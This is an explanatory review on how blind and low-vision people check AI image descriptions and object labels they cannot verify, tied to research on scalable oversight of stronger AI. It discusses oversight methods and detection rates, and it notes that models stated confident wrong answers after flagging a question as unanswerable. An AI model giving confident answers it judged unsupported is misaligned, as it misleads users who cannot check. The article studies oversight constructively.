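# People who rely on AI they cannot check: what blind users, translation users and patients show about overseeing stronger AI

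## The problem of judging AI output without access to the facts

A blind person who needs to know what a medicine label says can photograph the box with a phone and have an AI application read it aloud within seconds. The person then has to decide whether to act on the answer. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes someone with a visual impairment who holds two almost identical boxes, takes the one the AI indicated, and learns only on checking later that the answer, which had sounded certain, was wrong.

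*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly use AI to describe photographs. Of these, 39 (45%) said they would rely on AI most often or almost always to read a medication label, although several of the tools warn against it. Some respondents had received wrong information about medicines. One called the pharmacy because the prescriptions were taking far too long to finish. Another heard the name of a medicine they knew they had never had. Respondents could report only the errors they eventually noticed, so the survey doesn't show how many they missed.

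Blind people have other ways to identify a medicine. *Interventions to improve the safe and effective use of medicines*, a systematic review, lists labels with chips that announce the contents when scanned, containers with Braille labels, and plastic clips that let people tell eye-drop bottles apart by touch. Each of these is an independent check, meaning information about the ground truth that does not come from the AI being checked. The ground truth is the fact that an output is about, in this case the words printed on the box. Without an independent check, a person has only the answer itself and what they already know, which is sometimes enough. In interviews reported in *More Than Just Access* (2026), blind and low-vision users generally could not verify what the AI told them, but one caught an error in a measurement task because they knew the subject.

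### Scalable oversight

AI researchers face a similar difficulty with systems whose work is too complex for people to judge. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people, or weaker AI, supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. The overseer is the person who decides whether to accept, reject or act on an AI output. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem the field is trying to solve: people want AI to extend what they can do where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need that same judgement to be confident that the AI is reliable there.

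Four proposals come up repeatedly. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge, on the assumption that the truthful side will find it easier to persuade. AI-written critiques point the overseer to possible flaws in an output, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a critique can also describe a problem that does not exist. Task decomposition breaks a hard question into easier ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) outlines a version in which people check the easier parts and their judgements are used to reach a verdict on the whole. Weak-to-strong training uses labels from a weaker supervisor to train a strong model, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

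Much of this research uses the overseer's judgements to train models, whereas the person holding the medicine box is judging a single answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) connects the two. Once a model is in use, its overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. Debate researchers call this arrangement consultancy and use it as a baseline in their experiments. Both training and use depend on the overseer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, because without it human raters reward errors and users act on them.

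### How an overseer can lack the truth

An overseer may be unable to perceive the facts needed to check an AI's output. A blind person cannot see a label, and someone who knows no Korean cannot tell what a Korean sentence means. A sighted neighbour or a bilingual colleague could often check in seconds, but such a helper may not be available, the help may cost too much, or the matter may be too private to share.

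A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually lacks expertise rather than perception. The patient can feel the symptom and read the whole reply, but doesn't have the training to know whether the reply follows from the symptom. Asking someone else helps little unless that person is a clinician, and even a clinician may want an examination or a test before giving an opinion. Scalable oversight mostly concerns a more extreme form of this problem, in which the overseer can see the whole computer program or proof but cannot tell whether it is correct. Some laboratory experiments imitate this by hiding from the judge a text that the AI can read, although strictly speaking that takes away perception, not expertise.

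The record needed to check an AI's output may also no longer exist. If software transcribes a conversation and then deletes the recording, even a reader with perfect hearing and full command of the subject can check only whether the transcript is plausible. Those who were present may remember what they said, but memory is a poor substitute for the audio. A better check is possible only if someone decides beforehand to keep the recording.

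These conditions can overlap. A blind patient who photographs a label and asks whether the dose is safe cannot see the print and may not know the pharmacology either. The conditions are still worth separating because an aid that works for one may do nothing for another. A clear explanation of why a dose is safe might help a patient who can read the label, but it does not help a blind patient if the AI misread the number.

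In all of these cases the limitation comes from the situation, not the person's ability. A sighted tourist can't read a box printed in an unfamiliar script either, and a blind user may not need AI if the box has a Braille label. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *Misfitting With AI*, based on interviews with 26 blind people. They borrow the term "misfitting" from the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, who uses it for a mismatch between a body and its surroundings. Developers build most computer vision for sighted people, using sighted people's data, and many of the features meant to explain its output, such as heatmaps laid over an image, are visual. The interviewees tried the tools on familiar objects, used touch and other senses, compared applications, and chose when to involve a sighted person. We can therefore learn something from their results about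 what capable, motivated overseers can do with the checks available to them.

### Measuring whether errors are caught

Three rates describe an overseer's position. The AI's error rate, *e*, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The error detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer identifies as wrong. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects.

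What matters most to someone about to swallow a tablet is a fourth number, the accepted error rate: of the outputs that the overseer accepts, how many are wrong? It follows from the other three. A share *e* of all outputs is wrong, and the overseer misses 1 − *d* of those, so wrong outputs that get through make up *e*(1 − *d*) of the total. A share 1 − *e* is correct, and the overseer lets through 1 − *f* of those, which adds (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). The two products together are everything the overseer accepts. Dividing the wrong part by the whole gives

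accepted error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and an overseer catches half of its errors but also rejects 5% of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and the overseer accepts 50 of them. The overseer also accepts 855 of the 900 correct outputs. So 50 of the 905 accepted outputs are wrong, or about 5.5%. Catching half of the errors therefore reduces the error rate among accepted outputs by a little less than half.

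The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate beside it, as a comparison of four overseers of the same AI makes clear.

| Overseer (AI wrong 10% of the time) | *d* | *f* | Correct outputs rejected, per 1,000 | Accepted error rate | Right verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Rejects half at random | 50% | 50% | 450 | 10.0% | 50.0% |
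| Worked example | 50% | 5% | 45 | 5.5% | 90.5% |
| Suspicious of most things | 80% | 40% | 360 | 3.6% | 62.0% |

The overseer who tosses a coin catches as many errors as the one in the worked example, but the error rate among accepted answers stays at *e*, as it does whenever *d* equals *f*. The suspicious overseer has the safest set of accepted answers but rejects 360 good ones. Each of those rejections may mean that a blind person has to take another photograph or call a volunteer.

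Signal detection theory makes this distinction precise by separating the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to report one of them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is the tendency to report an error given the same apparent evidence. The standard measure of sensitivity is z(*d*) − z(*f*), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. It comes to 1.64 for the overseer in the worked example and 1.09 for the suspicious one, who rejects more outputs but is worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. A warning can likewise raise *d* by making users warier, without making them better at spotting errors.

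Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because it can hide differences in how overseers judge. In the table, the overseer who accepts everything gives the right verdict 90.0% of the time and the one who catches half of the errors does so 90.5% of the time, a difference that a small study would miss. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people who worked with an AI that recommended an answer were about as accurate overall as people who worked with a different design, but they required less evidence before deciding, which changes the kind of mistake they are prone to make.

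*Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for the error rate among AI answers that skip review: the base error rate times the share of errors that review misses, divided by the share of answers that go unreviewed. In the worked example, this is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.905, again 5.5%. The paper also cautions that reductions in risk are comparable only between methods tried on the same population of outputs, because the same improvement in detection removes more risk where errors are common.

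The base rate can also shift without the overseer noticing. Garg and colleagues tested four models on photographs of household products that blind people had taken. The best model identified 98% of products correctly in clear photographs and 75% in photographs with blur, bad framing or similar faults. If an overseer kept *d* at 50% and *f* at 5%, the accepted error rate would be about 1% for the clear photographs and 15% for the poor ones. In practice, *d* and *f* would probably change too. A blind user often cannot tell which sort of photograph they have taken, and so cannot tell which error rate applies.

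Labels vary between studies, and some are reversed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) calls a missed error overreliance and needless doubt about a correct output underreliance, which correspond to 1 − *d* and *f*. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "false alarm" to mean accepting incorrect advice, so a high false alarm rate there means that people missed many errors, not that they rejected good answers.

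### Detection, trust and the final decision

Studies of people who use AI often report how much users trust it, but trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed research on decisions made with AI advice and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the right answers. Someone may trust a system that happens to agree with them, or use one they distrust because they have no alternative. Of 729 search results, 22 studies met the review's criteria, which included an objective measure of whether people relied on advice appropriately.

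In a diary study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an application built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for two weeks in late 2024. Participants rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average, but when the researchers compared its answers with the photographs, they found that 22.2% of the answerable follow-up questions had received wholly or partly incorrect replies. Some errors were as small as a single digit, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

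A detection rate cannot be calculated from those two figures. The 22.2% is an estimate of *e*, and an average trust score of 3.76 could come from people who gave correct answers about 4.5 and wrong ones about 1.1, or from people who gave every answer the same rating. The first possibility is unlikely, since only 26 of 446 completed entries received a 1 or a 2. That suggests many errors passed without suspicion, but we cannot tell how many, because participants rated whole entries while the researchers scored individual questions. Low ratings typically came when the user could check at once by acting on the answer or asking someone. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould, heard that it had none, and gave a low rating after learning otherwise from a friend nearby.

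To measure how well people detect errors, a researcher has to know which outputs are wrong, show people both wrong and correct ones, and record their verdict on each. Neither a single score for the whole system nor a measure of their confidence can replace this. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

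Detecting an AI's errors and making a good final decision are separate matters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats error detection as one level of effective oversight and places synergy above it. In synergy, people intervene on wrong outputs and leave good ones alone, to the point where person and AI together do better than either would separately. A blind person who rightly suspects that an application misread a label still does not know the dose, and the outcome depends on whether they can reach a pharmacist. People can also make good decisions without detecting any errors. An overseer who accepts everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time will act on correct information 90% of the time. People who choose better with an AI than without one have therefore benefited from it, but they may not have caught any of its mistakes.

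## Blind users checking object recognition

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) asked blind people to identify the mistakes of an object recognition app. The experiment began at the University of Maryland and had 12 participants aged 32 to 70. Three were totally blind, five could perceive light, and four were legally blind, a category that includes people with some remaining sight. The researchers delivered the equipment to participants' homes and watched over a video call, partly through a camera in smart glasses.

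Each participant received 15 packaged groceries, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, two flavors of LaCroix sparkling water, dill, oregano, diced tomatoes and chicken broth. An experimenter went through the list first. The participant then picked up an object at random, photographed it with a phone app called URCam, heard a spoken label, and said whether the label was right and how sure they were. Everyone completed the set of 15 objects twice, for 30 trials per person and 360 in all.

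URCam used InceptionV3, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. Hong and Kacorri trained it further on 3,375 photographs that blind people had taken of the same 15 products in an earlier study.

### How the app abstained

For each photograph, the classifier divided a probability of 1 among the 15 labels. URCam announced the most probable label only if its probability was at least 0.4 and the entropy of the 15 probabilities was no higher than 2.0. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, from zero when one label has all of it to a maximum when all 15 are equally likely. Otherwise, the app said "Don't know" and the participant kept taking photographs until it announced a label.

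Suppose the classifier gives oregano 0.45 and divides the other 0.55 evenly among the remaining 14 labels. Oregano passes the first limit, but the entropy is about 2.1 with natural logarithms (3.1 in base 2), so the app says "Don't know." If the classifier instead gives Coca-Cola 0.46, Diet Coke 0.44, and the other 13 labels an equal share of the last 0.10, the entropy is about 1.2 (1.7 in base 2). The app then announces Coca-Cola, although Diet Coke was almost as likely. The rule filters out photographs when the probability is spread across many labels, but not when two similar products are nearly tied.

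Participants heard "Don't know" 216 times, in about eight of each person's 30 trials. Most often they responded by turning the object to show the camera another side. They also moved the camera or changed the background, and they tried again without changing anything only ten times. The message was useful because participants could act on it without having to spot an error themselves. But when the app did announce a label, it was wrong 24% of the time, and only the participants could catch those errors.

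### How many errors participants caught

On average, each of the 12 participants encountered 7.33 wrong labels, recognized 3.17 of them as wrong and accepted 3.67. Each also accepted an average of 21.83 correct labels and rejected 0.83.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Unaccounted for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App right | 262 | 10 | 0 | 272 |
| App wrong | 44 | 38 | 6 | 88 |

The published averages for the four outcomes add up to 29.5 trials per person, not 30, and the missing half-trial comes entirely from trials with wrong labels. The averages for how certain participants felt also add up to 29.5, so six trials in total most likely had no usable verdict. In seven other trials, participants could not tell whether the label was right. Hong and Kacorri counted these as very uncertain rejections, which may slightly overstate the number of caught errors.

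The reported mean detection rate is 49%, but dividing 38 caught errors by 88 wrong labels gives 43%. The first figure averages 12 individual rates, so each person counts equally, while the second counts each error equally. For example, if one person catches three of four errors and another catches three of twelve, the average of their rates is 50%, but their pooled rate is six of sixteen, or 37.5%. The pooled rate in the experiment would rise to 50% if participants had in fact caught all six missing errors.

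The 12 individual rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. This gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of roughly 29% to 69%, so "about half" is a fair summary for these people but only a rough estimate for blind users in general.

Of the labels participants accepted, 3.67 / (21.83 + 3.67), or about 14%, were wrong, compared with 24% of labels before anyone checked. The figure would be 16% if participants had accepted the six missing errors. Human checking thus lowered the error rate by between a third and two-fifths, and participants rejected fewer than 4% of the correct labels. When they did reject a label, they were right 38 times out of 48. They scored about 1.6 on the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory, close to the overseer in the earlier worked example. They were fairly good at telling right labels from wrong ones, but much more inclined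 to accept a label than to reject it.

### What touch can verify

Touch gave participants an independent check on the app, and for many purposes it is an excellent one. In *Identifying objects by touch*, Klatzky, Lederman and Metzger (1985) blindfolded 20 sighted students, masked sounds with white noise, and handed them 100 common objects to name. The students got 96% right, usually within three seconds. In *Early blindness modulates haptic object recognition*, Leo, Gori and Sciutti (2022) describe the evidence as mixed on whether people blind from birth recognize objects by touch faster or more accurately than sighted people.

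The students' objects included a whistle, a sponge and a padlock, which differ in shape and texture. Groceries are harder to tell apart because manufacturers put different contents into the same kind of container. Of the 15 products in the Maryland experiment, 11 were similar to at least one other: four canned drinks, three salty snacks, two coffees and two dried herbs. One participant found it easy to reject a label that confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth, because broth moves like a liquid. But Coca-Cola and Diet Coke feel the same in the hand. Hong and Kacorri attribute the low detection rate to pairs like this, although their evidence is mainly what participants said, not a count of errors for each product.

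Touch and the app are also likely to fail on the same products. If a photograph misses the printed label, the classifier has little to use except the package's shape and size, which is roughly what the user can feel. The abstention rule doesn't help much here, since it still allows an answer when two colas are nearly tied. Touch provides information separate from the app's, but that information may not distinguish the products the app confused.

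One participant caught an error by comparing the app's answers. It had called both LaCroix cans apricot, but she knew from the list that one of them was mango, so she could tell that one answer was wrong, but not which. Another participant got different answers for the same object in the two rounds and ended up unsure of both.

How easily a person can detect an error by touch has little to do with how much harm the error could do. Respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues described AI tools that identified a pair of boots as food and green beans as spark plugs, mistakes that anyone holding the object would notice. Another respondent, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, reported that a tool had identified canned pears as canned peaches. If a tool had instead identified peaches as pears, the mistake could have put him in danger, and feeling the can would not have revealed it.

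Other senses and familiar surroundings extend what a person can verify. Choudhury (2026) points out in *The Perceptual Gap* that someone can check a description of a photograph's background if they took the photograph in their own home, but not if they took it outdoors. Remaining sight also helps. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a study of an app that highlights objects in the street for people with low vision, reports that every participant noticed recognition errors by comparing the highlights with what they could see. At least one legally blind participant in the Maryland experiment relied on sight as well as texture. The average detection rate therefore combines people who had different checks available, which may explain some of the spread.

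Designers can also let users choose by touch what an AI describes. *TouchScribe* (2026) tested a system that describes objects aloud as a person handles them. Participants completed 27 of 32 tasks, and all of them told two similar objects apart by brand name, spice label or bottle color. However, those details came from the AI, and handling the objects did not confirm that they were true. Some participants had trouble sorting four similar bottles because the system invented or omitted text on curved surfaces.

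### Confidence and everyday checking

If participants in the Maryland experiment had acted only on the accepted labels they felt sure about, they would have been wrong almost as often. They were certain or very certain in 90% of the trials where they accepted a correct label and 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one. Applied to the counts above, these percentages mean that about 13.5% of the confidently accepted labels were wrong, against 14.4% of all accepted labels. Confidence was more informative when participants rejected a label. They were certain or very certain in 76% of justified rejections but only 40% of mistaken ones.

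Eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were difficult to identify, even though the group missed about half. A missed error feels the same as a correct answer, so people can judge the difficulty only from the errors they notice. Repetition did not improve detection. The average detection rate was 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant, while the average time to reach a verdict fell from 6.75 to 4.22 seconds.

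Hong and Kacorri also interviewed participants about the camera apps they used in daily life, which gave 20 pairings of a person with an app. In nine pairings, the person never verified the results. Some said they trusted the app, and others said errors were obvious enough without checking. In six pairings, the person reported never encountering a misrecognition. One participant was more doubtful about such self-reports, saying, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know."

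Larger surveys also suggest that checking is uncommon or difficult. More than half of respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey rarely or never verified product descriptions with a sighted person. Nearly half said they already needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted from their usual tool, and over half preferred AI to human help when personal privacy mattered most. Asking for a second opinion may therefore take more time and mean giving up some privacy. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) surveyed 106 people, who often mentioned struggling to verify whether an AI's information was correct.

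The 49% detection rate comes from people who knew the researchers were interested in errors and had to give a verdict every time. In ordinary use, people probably make no deliberate check of many labels, which would lower detection. But at home they also know what they bought and where they put it, which would raise it. Interviewees said they cared more about errors in expiry dates, bills and currency, so they may save their effort for those.

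### Captions for images that nobody can touch

Blind people cannot check a photograph on social media by touch, and the text around it may be the only independent information they have. *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which six blind people read 14 Twitter posts with automatic captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had told the participants that software wrote the captions and that some would contain errors.

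Hillary Clinton wrote in one post that opponents might claim "our best days are behind us." The caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, but the photograph showed Clinton walking onto a stage. One participant reconciled the caption with the post by imagining that the skateboarder was an older man. She said she would probably have shared the post, although she had also said she normally asks her daughter about a picture before sharing it. Another participant heard a caption describing someone with a tennis racquet on a New York Times post about Italy's treatment of gay people, and guessed that the player might be gay. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David. Both captions began with a statement that the software was not really confident.

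These readers noticed that the captions fitted the posts badly, but they explained the mismatch instead of suspecting an error. This was partly reasonable, because the text of a post can make a caption seem odd but rarely rules it out. An editor might illustrate an article about Italy with almost anything. Touch is a stronger check, since a package of broth cannot feel like a bag of chips.

MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether different wording would make readers more skeptical. They showed ten posts to 100 blind and visually impaired people and randomly assigned each person to one style of caption. Some captions stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and others the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Half of the participants got numbers and half got equivalent phrases in words, but the choice between numbers and words made no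 significant difference.

When captions fitted their posts badly, people trusted them less if the wording stressed error than if it stressed correctness, averaging 1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale. They also rated these captions less helpful for understanding the image with the error wording, 3.4 against 3.8 out of 5. When captions fitted well, trust did not differ, and people rated the captions slightly more helpful with the error wording, 4.0 against 3.8. The error wording therefore made people warier only of the badly fitting captions, although the effects were small.

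But a caption can fit its post and still be false. One well-fitting caption, on a post requesting wildlife photographs, described a bear swimming when the picture showed two otters. The wording helped readers act when a caption seemed implausible, so it would do little against an error as plausible as the wrong flavor of sparkling water. The wording also depends on the software's estimate of its own accuracy, and the software gave a 98% chance that a photograph of an alligator crossing a golf course showed a horse. Participants rated trust and usefulness but did not judge whether each caption was correct, so the experiment gives no detection rate to compare with the 49%.

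### What carries over to newer models

The recognizers in both studies are obsolete, and so are several of the results. Current models would rarely mistake a politician on a stage for a skateboarder. The 24% error rate and the 14% that remained after checking are both figures for URCam.

The detection rate also depends partly on which kinds of errors the model makes. If a better model stops confusing tomatoes with broth but still sometimes confuses two soups, it makes fewer errors overall, but people will catch a smaller share of the remaining ones by touch. The tests by Garg and colleagues on models available in 2025 include errors that touch would not reveal. Given a badly framed photograph of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, all four models named a different brand of zero-sugar drink. Newer models have since replaced those four and may well identify that carton correctly, but a person still can't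 check the brand by touch.

Abstention also works differently in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary sentences. URCam's designers set fixed limits on the classifier's probabilities, whereas a vision-language model has to state that a photograph doesn't contain the answer. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) counted 38% as unanswerable in a sample of 600 questions that blind users had asked about their photographs. *VisionTrap* (2025) reports that, while a test of such questions was being prepared, models often identified a question as unanswerable in their reasoning and then gave a confident wrong answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) adds that many tests offer "unanswerable" as an explicit option. These tests measure whether a model can make that judgement when prompted, but a blind user who asks what a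 label says needs the model to abstain unprompted.

The findings about people are more likely to last. A more accurate model doesn't change what users can distinguish by touch, and it gives them even less reason to verify each answer. Users probably also remain highly confident about the errors they miss, since those errors still feel like correct answers. There is less evidence that users explain mismatches away, and it comes mainly from the six people whom MacLeod and colleagues observed. That habit could matter more with current apps, which produce whole paragraphs where URCam gave a single label. Hong and Kacorri expected errors in such descriptions to be harder to detect.

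## Blind users checking long image descriptions

Apps built on vision-language models describe a photograph in a paragraph or more. In Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes phone app, the user takes a picture, the app sends it to an OpenAI model, and a screen reader speaks the model's description. The user can then ask follow-up questions. Microsoft's Seeing AI has separate modes for short text, documents, products and scenes. Meta's smart glasses have a camera in the frame, so the wearer can ask about something without holding up a phone.

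*AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported on a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users long answers instead of the specific information they needed. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of such answers. The team, mostly at Maryland, collected 418 interactions between Be My AI and 11 blind people, 55 in the laboratory and 363 during ten days of everyday use. The median everyday interaction contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app. Users could not attach a question to the first photograph, and more than half complained that they often had to sit through a general description before they could ask what they wanted to know.

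A model writes a long image description by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the photograph and the text so far. Some words reflect what is in the photograph and others reflect what similar photographs usually contain, but both read equally smoothly. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, describe several kinds of error. A model may invent a family picture in an empty frame, misread 6 mg as 8 mg, or leave out the warning on a medicine label. It may also state a guess or opinion as fact, such as that an outfit is business casual.

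One paragraph can contain several of these faults among many true statements. The person checking it therefore has to judge each claim separately, which is more work than checking the single label from an object recognition app.

### Everyday use and reported harm

The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) draws on a 2025 survey of 1,735 adults in the United States, 1,070 of them with disabilities. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyzed the answers of 622 people in the same survey who used AI to describe images or read text aloud. Of these, 290 were blind or had low vision. In that group, 93% used AI to read text, and 76% used it to find out details of objects, such as what was in a can. Just over half (51%) used the tools at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users.

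Sixty-one of the 290 blind and low-vision users (21%) said that an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 29 of the 332 sighted users (9%). Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that this is because blind users can't confirm a description by eye and may use the tools for riskier tasks. How often people use the tools probably matters too. Someone who asks for descriptions every day is far more likely to encounter a harmful error than someone who asks once a month, so the survey doesn't show that any single description is more dangerous for a blind user.

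One respondent avoided serious mistakes on a tax form only by checking the AI's information with a person. Another asked for the directions on a tube of skin medicine and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. That error was obvious, but the respondent might not have noticed a wrong number of daily applications.

Participants in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues considered 83% of the 302 everyday interactions with short follow-up questions successful. But someone who never noticed a misreading could also have reported success. A few participants accepted wrong answers, typically about complicated layouts such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs, where answers were hard to check and they trusted the AI by default.

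### How users check an answer

Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 people in September and October 2023. All of them used Seeing AI, and seven also used Be My AI, which was then new. Most of the interviewees' advice to beginners was to experiment with the apps. One interviewee tried Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. The interviewee guessed that the model had recognized one tequila, inferred that another was next to it, and made up a name for the second.

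People who test an app on familiar things learn what kinds of mistakes to expect, but those tests don't show whether a later answer about something unfamiliar is right. What people learn also goes out of date. A participant in the experiment by Chen and colleagues remembered Be My AI as very bad with numbers at first and much better later.

Blind users catch some errors using background knowledge. In the Maryland study, Be My AI gave the expiration date on a bag of salad as February 2024, and the user knew it couldn't be that old. Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees corrected "dot corn" to "dot com" without much thought. But one interviewee photographed a work document dated 10/01, meaning January 10, and Seeing AI said the paperwork was due by October 1. Both dates were plausible. If the app had read out the digits as printed, the user could have considered both meanings, but it gave only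 one.

Blind users can check descriptions by touch and hearing, much as they check single labels. An app described one interviewee's package as something that might be an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the interviewee felt through the cellophane that it was corn on the cob. Another was fairly sure from the feel of the fabric that a shirt was the lavender one, although Seeing AI had called it light blue. People can also test an answer by acting on it. One interviewee asked Be My AI to read the extension number of their work phone, then called it and reached the school counselor.

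Asking the app again is less informative. When Be My AI called a white cane a hiking pole, the user asked which of the two it was, and the app repeated the mistake. When the person with the wrong extension number pointed out the error, the app apologized. In both conversations the model had no new information about the right answer, so neither its repeated answer nor its apology was good evidence of what was correct.

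Several interviewees compared apps or devices, which sometimes left them with two answers and no way to choose between them. One person got conflicting descriptions of a room from two recognition apps, TapTapSee and Seeing AI. One description included a clock and the other a hat. Someone else could tell that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but saw no point in trying Seeing AI because the buttons had symbols instead of text. A second app is useful only if it can do the task, and the user needs other information to settle a disagreement.

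### Comparing nine descriptions

Chen and colleagues built a tool that makes this comparison automatically. It sends the same photograph and question three times each to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to get nine descriptions. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits these into small factual claims and groups the claims about the same thing. It then writes a combined description, which lists the alternatives side by side with the number of descriptions supporting each, and a shorter summary of where the models' descriptions agree, where they disagree, and which claims come from only one model.

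To test the tool, the researchers recruited 15 experienced users of AI descriptions, nine of them totally blind and six with some light perception. They chose nine difficult images, six from a collection of photographs taken by blind people and three from Reddit. Three involved tasks that models do poorly, such as reading a crowded map or working out which way to turn a washing machine dial. Another three were of poor quality, including a photograph of a medicine bottle. The last three called for an opinion, for example on whether a shirt matched a pair of pants.

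Each of the 15 participants saw three images with a single description, three with a plain list of all nine descriptions, and three with the combined description and summary. Every format therefore had 45 viewings. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out any claims they considered incorrect, speculative or just opinion. They also rated the reliability of what they had read from 1 to 7. The researchers then checked the flagged claims against the images.

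| Claims that participants flagged | Single description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinion | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Average per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

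When given a single description, participants rated its reliability 5.78 on average and flagged only seven incorrect claims in 45 viewings, even though they had been asked to look for faults and the researchers had picked images that are hard for models. Participants flagged significantly more claims and gave significantly lower ratings in both formats with nine descriptions.

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred some form of comparison over a single description, and 11 ranked the short summary first. Thirteen found the plain list too much to process. A screen reader speaks the nine paragraphs one after another, so the listener has to remember the earlier ones, while a sighted reader can glance back and forth between them.

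### Whether people caught a larger share of errors

Chen and colleagues report that their summary format led participants to identify 4.9 times as many unreliable claims, 118 instead of 24. Those totals include opinions, irrelevant remarks and correct claims that participants flagged by mistake. If we count only the claims that the researchers confirmed as incorrect or speculative, the number still rose from 18 to 91, a ratio of 5.1, so mistaken flags don't explain the increase.

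A more serious problem is that nine descriptions contain more wrong claims than one, which gives participants more errors to find. The researchers counted the errors that participants flagged, not the errors in each set of descriptions, so the experiment gives no detection rate for any format.

The number of incorrect claims that participants flagged rose ninefold, from 7 to 63, but participants also had nine times as many descriptions. If every description had contained the same number of errors and no two had shared an error, participants would have caught the same share of errors as before. However, models repeat some of each other's mistakes, so the number of different errors grows less than ninefold, and whether the tool improved detection depends on how much less.

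With one description, participants flagged 0.16 incorrect claims per image. If a single description of one of these images contains two incorrect claims on average, they caught 8% of them. With the summary, they flagged 1.4 per image. That would be about 18% of the errors if the nine descriptions contained eight different errors in total, but about 9% if they contained 15, barely more than with one description. For the plain list, the same assumptions give 12% and 6%, so participants might have caught a smaller share of errors with the list than with a single description.

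The share of flags that were justified is somewhat more encouraging. Excluding opinions and irrelevant remarks, 18 of 23 flags (78%) were right with a single description, 69 of 86 (80%) with the list, and 91 of 104 (88%) with the summary. Mistaken flags increased more slowly than justified ones, which probably wouldn't have happened if the extra descriptions had only made people warier. But the figure for the single description depends on only five mistaken flags. Pooling descriptions may also raise the share of distinct claims that are wrong, because descriptions of the same image tend to repeat the same correct claims but often make different errors. Someone flagging claims at random would then be right more often too.

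The fall in perceived reliability is also hard to interpret. Lower ratings were probably justified for these images, but the experiment included no easy images, where the best response would have been to keep trusting the description. We therefore can't tell whether the tool would also make people doubt good descriptions.

A more decisive experiment would give all participants the same description, with a known set of errors, and give only some of them the comparison. It would also better match what users need, because someone who wants to know the dose on a bottle isn't helped by spotting eight extra mistakes in descriptions they would otherwise never have heard.

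Even so, a disagreement between models can show a user what to check independently. One participant heard one model describe a medicine bottle as square and another describe it as round, and said he could have told the shape if he had been holding it. He would then have trusted the mistaken model less. If he had heard only one description, he might never have thought to check.

### Errors that agreement hides

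When participants had several descriptions, they looked almost exclusively for differences between them. Inconsistency was the reason for 97 of the 101 flags with the list and 112 of the 118 with the summary. This strategy can't find correlated errors, which several systems share, because the descriptions agree on them.

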